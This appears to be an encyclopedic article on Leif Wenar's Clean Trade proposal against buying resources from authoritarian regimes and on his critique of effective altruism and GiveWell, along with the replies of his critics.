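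That reply works only if China accepts the tariffs. Cato Unbound's *Inviting an Endless Cycle of Tit-for-Tat Tariffs?* (2008) raises the danger of retaliation in its title. Wenar answered that the World Trade Organization (WTO) could not let China retaliate, since the tariffs only recover stolen property, and he compared them to the 1990 sanctions that kept Iraq from selling Kuwaiti oil. But the United Nations imposed those sanctions, whereas under Wenar's scheme each importing country would decide by itself whose oil was stolen. China could also retaliate without the WTO's permission.

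The philosopher Christopher Wellman objected to the trust on moral grounds. In *The Resource Curse and Leif Wenar’s “Clean Hands Trust”* (Cato Unbound, 2008), he compared buyers of a dictator's oil to merchants who trade guns for slave-grown cotton. He argued that people who buy shirts made from such cotton do not clean their hands by paying the slaves afterwards. This seems right, but it does little to weaken the case for the trust, which could still discourage purchases and compensate the oil's owners even if it didn't absolve shoppers.

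The Lacey Act, which *Blood Oil* praises, bans imports of illegally logged wood. Pelc says it would never have passed without American loggers who wanted protection from foreign competition. Wenar welcomes such allies, but Pelc thinks they will bend the rules to increase their own profits, so that might makes right at home instead of abroad. He adds that a ban on Saudi oil, which takes the least energy to extract, would increase demand for oil from fracking and tar sands.

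Pelc makes a weaker argument when he asks whether American property law is also complicit if a factory owner drinks away the profits. The factory belongs to him, so his customers are not receiving stolen goods.

### Would it help the people who own the oil?

In *Property rights and the resource curse*, Wisor (2012) accepts that the trade is morally objectionable but argues that reformers should put reducing harm before enforcing property rights. He thinks that Wenar overlooks how complicated the resource curse is and that clean trade would not reduce the harm. Gentile fears that a boycott would make life worse for poor people in the exporting countries, at least in the short term, and doubts that they would put popular sovereignty ahead of food and water.

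Wenar had given two answers to this objection in 2007. The first was that the rules of ownership forbid the trade whatever the consequences, and that anyone worried about poverty must find a legitimate way to relieve it. The second was that the money doesn't help ordinary people anyway, because it pays for the soldiers who oppress them. The second answer is better, but it makes the dispute about evidence again. It works for Equatorial Guinea, where the rulers kept nearly everything. It is less convincing for a large country whose oil revenue also pays for schools and food imports, and the stricter test in *Blood Oil* covers more countries of that kind.

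Even a poorer dictator might not give way, and Gochberg asks what would persuade one to hand over power peacefully. Wenar answers that the oil companies would change sides, because if they could get the oil legally only from a minimally decent government, they and their own governments would work to bring one about. But they might settle for the appearance of one. In Cato Unbound's *Wenar Proposal vs Realpolitik* (2008), John Ghazvinian, who had written a book about African oil, suggested that Obiang might need only to act a bit more like Omar Bongo, then the ruler of Gabon, and set up a weak opposition.

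Critics have challenged Wenar's line between acceptable and unacceptable trading partners from both sides. Andrei Illarionov, a former economic adviser to Vladimir Putin, objected in 2008 that Wenar had no principled way to restrict trade with Equatorial Guinea but not with Russia. Russia also fails the wider test in *Blood Oil*. This answers Illarionov but exposes Wenar to Gentile's complaint that his proposal would end up limiting trade to liberal societies. Rawls wanted liberal peoples to tolerate "decent" peoples that are not democracies. Wenar's four conditions seem to leave room for a decent monarchy that informs and consults its people. "Not Free" is a cruder measure, and Pelc notes that it includes countries like Vietnam.

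### Does a people really own its oil?

Weis (2015), in *Resources and the property rights curse*, describes Wenar's proposal as perhaps the most promising attempt to use legal concepts to guide questions of global justice on which philosophers are deadlocked. How much guidance they can give depends on what the law means. Wenar calls popular resource sovereignty "settled international law", but Gochberg doubts that the states that signed the treaties agree on what it involves. The words "freely dispose" could describe political control rather than property. Wenar replied in a footnote that this would change the language of his argument but not its conclusion, since both are rights to control resources. His reply preserves the claim that Obiang should not be selling the oil, but does less to support the comparison with a stolen watch, which requires property in the ordinary sense.

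Gentile asks why a people should own the resources beneath its land. Being born in Norway rather than Malawi is luck, and some philosophers conclude that natural resources belong to humanity as a whole. Wenar starts from what most people already believe. Suppose a diver finds oil half a mile off the French coast. Anyone who would check French law before deciding whether the diver owns the oil already accepts that it is France's to allocate. The example works against libertarians who think the finder owns the oil, but it doesn't explain why the oil should belong to the French rather than to everyone.

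In *Beyond Blood Oil* (2018), Wenar extended his views and replied to five critics. *Get the deeper story…*, a web page about the two books, names the critics as Michael Blake, Aaron James, Christopher Kutz, Anna Stilz and Nazrin Mehdiyeva. The first four are university philosophers, legal scholars or political theorists, and Mehdiyeva specialises in energy security. In *Getting to Yes*, Gray and Kalyalya (2019) argued that passing Clean Trade laws in developed countries would not be enough, and advised activists to use the many other kinds of regulation that now cross borders.

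### Has any government adopted Clean Trade?

No state appears to have passed a Clean Trade Act or set up a Clean Hands Trust, but some governments regulate particular minerals. The Kimberley Process, which began in 2003, certifies that diamonds do not come from mines held by rebels, and American and European rules require companies to check their supply chains for tin, tungsten, tantalum and gold from conflict areas. According to Gümplová, these schemes have had modest results. The Kimberley Process also does not cover the case that most concerns Wenar, in which the government itself is the armed group selling the resources.

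Russia's invasion of Ukraine brought governments closer to Wenar's policies, though for different reasons. President Biden banned imports of Russian oil, gas and coal in March 2022, and Congress voted to make the ban law, as BCLP's *Congress Votes to Impose Trade Punishments on Russia and Belarus* reports. Europe kept buying, and Russia earned about €62 billion from these fuels in the first two months of the war. Gümplová thinks Wenar's analysis fits Russia well but doubts that accusing buyers of complicity will move them, since most people cannot choose how to heat their homes. She would rely on states' legal duty to oppose a war of aggression. Wenar also connected oil with the war in his interview with Chillmon.

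In August 2026, the United States Senate voted 86 to 11 for a bill that comes nearer to the tariffs Wenar proposed. According to Steptoe's *The Lindsey O. Graham Russia Sanctions Act of 2026*, it would let the president impose tariffs on the five largest importers of Russian oil and gas. Wenar would set such tariffs at the value of the oil and save the proceeds for the Russian people, whereas the senators wrote the bill to sanction Russia.

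## How did he come to write about effective altruism, and how was he answered?

Wenar was interested in aid before he wrote about oil, and he began with an argument by the Australian philosopher Peter Singer. In 1972 Singer asked readers to imagine walking past a shallow pond where a child is drowning. Almost everyone agrees they ought to wade in, even if it ruins their clothes. Singer inferred a general principle: if we can prevent something bad without sacrificing anything morally significant, we ought to do it. He added that donors could help a refugee from the famine in Bengal, through relief workers, almost as effectively as they could help a neighbour. If both claims are true, people in rich countries ought to give away far more than they do.

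Wenar wrote in WIRED that he set up a website in 1998 to tell people which charities were best. Around the turn of the millennium, over dinner in Bali, he asked some aid workers which charity saved the most lives. "None of them," a young Australian answered, in a passage that a reader quotes under Schliesser's post. The others laughed, then talked about corrupt officials and clueless bosses, and about lying awake hoping that their projects did more good than harm. Both stories come from Wenar himself, but the articles he published over the next few years are consistent with them.

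In "What We Owe to Distant Others" (2003), Wenar started from the moral theory of his teacher Scanlon and arrived at the factual question of whether individuals' efforts help. His 2006 article was about accountability, which means having to answer to the people affected by one's decisions, who can impose some sanction. Ideally, he wrote, the rich would answer to the poor for whether their aid works, but they do not and probably cannot. Aid charities answer to hardly anyone for whether they reduce poverty.

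This exasperated the economist John Quiggin. Writing as John Q (2024) in *Wenar on why you shouldn’t try to help poor people*, he asked why Wenar goes on about accountability if the most important kind is impossible and most other kinds would do harm. But Wenar had said only that accountability is worth having when it reduces poverty, and he had proposed an association of professional evaluators to provide some of it.

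Wenar also recalls a lecture by Toby Ord, the Oxford philosopher who co-founded Giving What We Can, which asks people to pledge part of their income to charity. He describes an exchange with Holden Karnofsky, who had left a hedge fund to start the charity evaluator GiveWell. The exchange with Karnofsky has some independent support, because Wenar thanked both him and Singer in his next article on aid.

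### The Donor's Question

In *Poverty is No Pond*, Wenar (2010) argued that people who want to help need an answer to what he called the Donor's Question, which is how each dollar or hour they give will affect the long-term well-being of people in other countries. Charities' advertisements cannot tell them, because the advertisements are meant to raise money. Experts rarely address the question and disagree about nearly everything related to it. Wenar divided the experts into believers, such as Jeffrey Sachs, and atheists, such as William Easterly, and recommended agnosticism.

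He grouped the difficulties under seven headings, all of them old news to people who work in aid.

| Challenge | One of Wenar's examples |
|---|---|
| Time, management and coordination | Some 40 donors once had 2,000 separate projects in Tanzania |
| Participation | Decaying dams and roads that never suited local skills and customs |
| Diversion of resources | Over four years, Ugandan schools received 13 per cent of the grants meant for them |
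| Economic effects | A World Bank project in Kenya paid its staff 12 to 24 times what a senior government economist earned |
| Aggregation | Free relief keeps herders in camps while other projects try to make them self-sufficient on their own land |
| Weakened government and dependency | Citizens press their government less when foreigners provide basic services |
| Social and cultural effects | Agencies that work through village elders give power to the most conservative people there |

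A project in Kenya replaced textbooks with flip charts. One analysis found that test scores rose by 20 per cent of a standard deviation, a second found 5 per cent, and a randomized trial found no improvement. Wenar accepted that randomized trials were the better method, but he thought they didn't help enough because they measure whether a project met its immediate goal, such as getting nets over beds, and almost never how it affected prices, corruption or local politics.

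He concluded that some aid probably leaves some people worse off than they would have been without it, even when it helps more than it harms overall, and that it is very difficult for donors to estimate the overall effects of their giving. He declined to say whether aid of any kind does more good than harm, and he warned readers not to use their uncertainty as an excuse for doing nothing.

### $820 a life

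Wenar tested GiveWell on what he considered its best case, the recommendation that seemed least likely to have side effects. PSI, an American charity, sold subsidised insecticide-treated bed nets, mainly in Africa, to prevent malaria. GiveWell estimated that it saved a life for between $623 and $2,367, and settled on $820. According to Wenar, the calculation used four inputs, all supplied by PSI:

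cost per life = budget ÷ (nets distributed × chance that a net is used × chance that a used net saves a life)

As an invented example, suppose a project spends $820,000 on 200,000 nets, families use half of them, and one used net in a hundred saves a life. The project then saves 1,000 lives at $820 each. If other agencies would have supplied a quarter of those nets anyway, the donors have saved only 750 extra lives, at about $1,093 each, although none of the four inputs has changed.

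Wenar raised this problem about Madagascar, where PSI said it was most cost-effective. UNICEF, the Red Cross and the health ministry were also distributing nets there, and a large funder might have made up for any missing donation. A randomized study in Kenya had found that charging for nets greatly reduced how many people took them, so PSI may have done worse than a charity that gave them away. PSI published no detailed budget, so donors could not know whether some of their money had reached the people who were misgoverning Madagascar. The ministry had also given out more than a million nets by itself, and Wenar asked whether citizens would have demanded more of it if foreigners had left it the whole job.

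An evaluator could correct for the first two problems by lowering its estimate of the lives saved. The last two are harder to correct for, because nobody knows how many deaths a weaker government causes. Wenar was right that an evaluator cannot answer the Donor's Question with four inputs. But a donor choosing between two charities may still find the estimates useful if they are too optimistic about both.

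His better complaint was that GiveWell treated good and bad effects differently. It told readers that its PSI estimate left out extra benefits, such as fewer non-fatal cases of malaria. Wenar reprinted the passage and added his own sentence saying that the estimate also left out risks, such as encouraging corruption.

### May a donor risk hurting someone?

Wenar argued that Singer's principle cannot guide people whose gifts might harm others, because it mentions only what the giver sacrifices. He suggested a different picture, in which a donor hands cash to a stranger who may try, with other strangers, to rescue children from a lake. To reach the water, they have to push through a crowded rave on a pier with no railings.

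Wenar conceded in a footnote that Singer's 1972 article briefly counted causing something comparably bad as a sacrifice. Theron Pummer, a philosopher at St Andrews, made a similar reply to Wenar in *Risky Giving*, some years before the WIRED essay. He wrote that Singer's argument can allow for a moral rule against harming people, and that the best charities still pass under such a rule.

He compares two imaginary cases. In the first, a hundred people are ill and each has a 20 per cent chance of survival. A drug in the water supply raises this to 80 per cent, even after allowing for a side effect that kills some of them. In the second, the drug raises the ill people's chance to 90 per cent, but a hundred healthy people also drink the water, and each has a 10 per cent chance of dying from it. In both cases, about 60 more people should survive. Yet the second seems worse, because the healthy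 people bear a risk and get nothing for it.

Wenar's list of harms looks more like the second case, since inflation or a stronger warlord can hurt people who never received a net. Pummer answers that controlling malaria probably improves the whole region's economy, so those people have a chance of benefiting too. This weakens the objection but doesn't remove it, because a farmer whose district falls to a better-armed militia has not obviously gained from economic growth elsewhere. Pummer adds that anyone still worried can fund research into charities, which carries almost no risk of hurting anyone.

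### Did GiveWell hide the harm?

Wenar returned to the subject in March 2024, when Bankman-Fried, who had financed effective altruist causes, was about to be sentenced for fraud. He had called GiveWell a fascinating new organisation in 2010, but now he began by suggesting that readers ask effective altruists how many people they have killed. He also treated the fraud as a product of the movement's philosophy. A forum post, *On Leif Wenar's Absurdly Unconvincing Critique Of Effective Altruism*, replied that this is like blaming a charity because Al Capone gave to it. The comparison is weak because effective altruists had encouraged people like Bankman-Fried to earn as much as they could and give it away, whereas no charity had led Capone into crime with its advice.

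Wenar accused GiveWell of advertising the lives its charities saved while keeping quiet about the deaths. One of its top charities, New Incentives, pays families to have their children vaccinated. In a subsection of GiveWell's analysis, Wenar found reports of armed attacks on places that held the cash, including one by a bandit who killed two people and kidnapped two children. He also pointed out that people use bed nets for fishing, which may deplete the fish they eat.

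GiveWell replied in *[Linkpost] Leif Wenar's The Deaths of Effective Altruism* (2024), a discussion on the Effective Altruism Forum. It said that its recommendations already took side effects into account, that most or all of Wenar's information was on its website, and that parts of the essay were misleading or inaccurate. Pummer had sent readers to GiveWell's discussion of overfishing years earlier. So GiveWell had discussed these harms publicly, though not where most donors would look.

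One commenter included the shootings in the calculation, writing that if two more people died for every $100,000 donated, the cost of saving a life would rise from $4,559 to $4,776. Those figures actually match one extra death, and two would raise the cost to about $5,000. Either way, the charity still looks like a good one. The commenter doubted that GiveWell should count the deaths at all, since a charity is not to blame when bandits rob it. But a donor who wants to know what a gift will do needs to know about likely deaths, whoever is to blame.

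Richard Pettigrew, a philosopher at Bristol, accepted this part of the criticism. He agreed that evaluators should be more open about harms and include them in their estimates, according to the summary of his reply in Longterm Wiki's *Leif Wenar's Criticisms of Effective Altruism*.

### MacAskill's numbers

Wenar was harshest about William MacAskill, an Oxford philosopher and one of the movement's founders. MacAskill had written that giving $3,000 to a lobbying group, the Clean Air Task Force, could cut carbon emissions by 3,000 tonnes a year. Wenar traced the figure to a report by one of Ord's research assistants, who had no obvious background in climate or energy. The assistant had asked the group and some of its funders how successful its campaigns had been, then filled the gaps with best guesses.

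A reader of Schliesser's post objected that the report runs to 174 pages and states its limits openly. This is a better defence of the report than of MacAskill, who gave readers the number without the limits. Some effective altruists agreed with Wenar on this point. In the *Linkpost* discussion, one who works on climate called a dollar a tonne "not credible", and another recalled advising MacAskill not to use the report as his main evidence.

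Wenar extended the complaint to expected value, which is calculated by multiplying how good or bad each possible outcome is by its probability and adding the results. When the probabilities are guesses, the answer can look far more exact than it is. A defender in the same discussion asked what GiveWell is supposed to do instead of publishing its best estimate. That is a fair question about bed nets, which researchers have tested in many trials, but it is harder to ask about the distant future, where nobody can check the guesses.

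Several commenters also thought the attack on MacAskill's competence was simply unfair, given his publications in leading philosophy journals.

### Does aid work?

MacAskill had argued that aid has achieved a lot, because life expectancy in sub-Saharan Africa rose from 36.7 years in 1950 to 56. Wenar called this "pure hooey", because even aid's strongest supporters would not credit it with the whole increase.

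Quiggin replied that aid could have caused a small part of the increase and still have been a bargain. If about $1 trillion of aid since the end of colonial rule had raised African life expectancy by one year and done nothing else, it would have added at least a billion years of life, at about $1,000 each. Rich countries pay $50,000 or more for an extra year through medical treatment. Quiggin assumed the one-year gain for the sake of argument, so the calculation shows only how little aid would have to achieve to be worth the money. One of his readers offered firmer evidence from PEPFAR, the American programme against HIV, which usually gets the credit for saving more than 25 million lives.

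But Quiggin was wrong to say that Wenar thinks aid is generally counterproductive. Wenar wrote that the risks of harm "absolutely" do not mean that aid fails. He said giving can be admirable, and compared it to a doctor prescribing drugs with known side effects. Some critics reply that readers will remember the bandits and not the disclaimer. They may be right about the effect on donations, though nobody seems to have measured it.

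### Who answers to whom?

These complaints rested on an argument Wenar had made in 2006, that people who intervene in poor people's lives should shift power to them and be accountable for the results. He said the movement's founders had not been accountable. He proposed two tests for anyone making a decision that could hurt strangers. In the "dearest test", the decision-maker looks a loved one in the eye and says he would make the same choice even if she were one of the people it might hurt. In the "mirror test", he asks his own reflection whether he would accept being the one who is hurt.

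These are tests of sincerity, and a reckless person could pass them. They also leave out the people who die if nobody acts. A philosopher who had criticised the essay raised this second objection under Wenar's later letter to effective altruists, and it is hard to answer. A donor could equally look at his daughter and imagine her as the child who gets malaria because he kept his money.

Wenar's example of shifting power was Aaron James, a philosopher and surfer who was also one of his critics in *Beyond Blood Oil*. James had helped people he knew on an Indonesian island with projects they wanted, working through a local man named Damo. Pettigrew objected that most of the world's wealth is far from most of its poverty, so people who help only where they have friends abandon those who need help most. Schliesser agreed that the example was too individualistic. One of Schliesser's readers answered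 that Wenar never meant everyone to copy James, and wanted political solutions that people develop for themselves. That reading fits Wenar's other work, but he did not make it clear in the essay.

Schliesser defended Wenar on another point, arguing that long-distance charity predictably benefits people with careers in aid and can distort local power. He thought Pettigrew had passed over this. The pond example also leaves out borders, institutions and history. South Korea went from great poverty to wealth within a generation, and foreign charity was not among the main reasons. Even so, Schliesser saw nothing wrong with giving to GiveWell and assumed it does more good than harm.

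### What he said about AI

AI takes up little of the essay. Wenar wrote that effective altruists had filled the board of OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, until they nearly crashed the company in November 2023. He described the movement's growing concern with human extinction and mentioned AI safety as an admirable aim. A commenter in the forum discussion complained that he dated the board appointments to after Bankman-Fried's foundation had opened. The complaint seems right, at least about Karnofsky, who joined the board about five years before that, in 2017.

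People who want faster AI development welcomed the essay, although Wenar had not argued against AI safety. Another commenter said that Guillaume Verdon, who leads a movement called effective accelerationism, linked to it with the words "It's over. We won." Wenar does not appear to have set out a fuller view of AI since.

### His letter to young effective altruists

Later in 2024 Wenar posted an *Open Letter to Young EAs* on the forum, saying that responses to the essay had prompted it. Judging from the replies, he now argued that donors take too much credit, because manufacturers, aid workers and the mothers who hang the nets all help to save a child, so the donor's share is small or even zero.

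Several readers answered with an argument from Wenar's former teacher Derek Parfit. In his example, four people are needed to rescue a hundred trapped miners, and a fifth is ready to step in. One of the four can claim a quarter of the rescue, or 25 lives. But if she goes elsewhere and saves ten people alone, the fifth person takes her place and 110 people live instead of 100. Dividing up the credit therefore leads to the wrong choice. One reader noted that it may still be good manners to share credit, since an aid worker who spends weeks handing out nets in the heat has reason to resent a donor who claims all of it.

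Wenar's advice about judgment was better received. He urged young people to get more experience of the world and ask whether they know enough to make recommendations that affect other people's lives. One reader replied that young people should also ask who will act if they don't, because AI companies will go ahead without knowing enough. Owen Cotton-Barratt, a researcher in the movement, found "significant flaws" in the letter but seriously recommended it in his *Quick takes*.

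Critics of the movement have also used Wenar's work. In October 2024 Crary cited him to support the first of her four objections, that human lives are more complicated than effective altruists admit. In 2026 Longterm Wiki still listed Pettigrew's reply to him as a source on how to evaluate charities, and rated it as indirectly relevant to AI safety.
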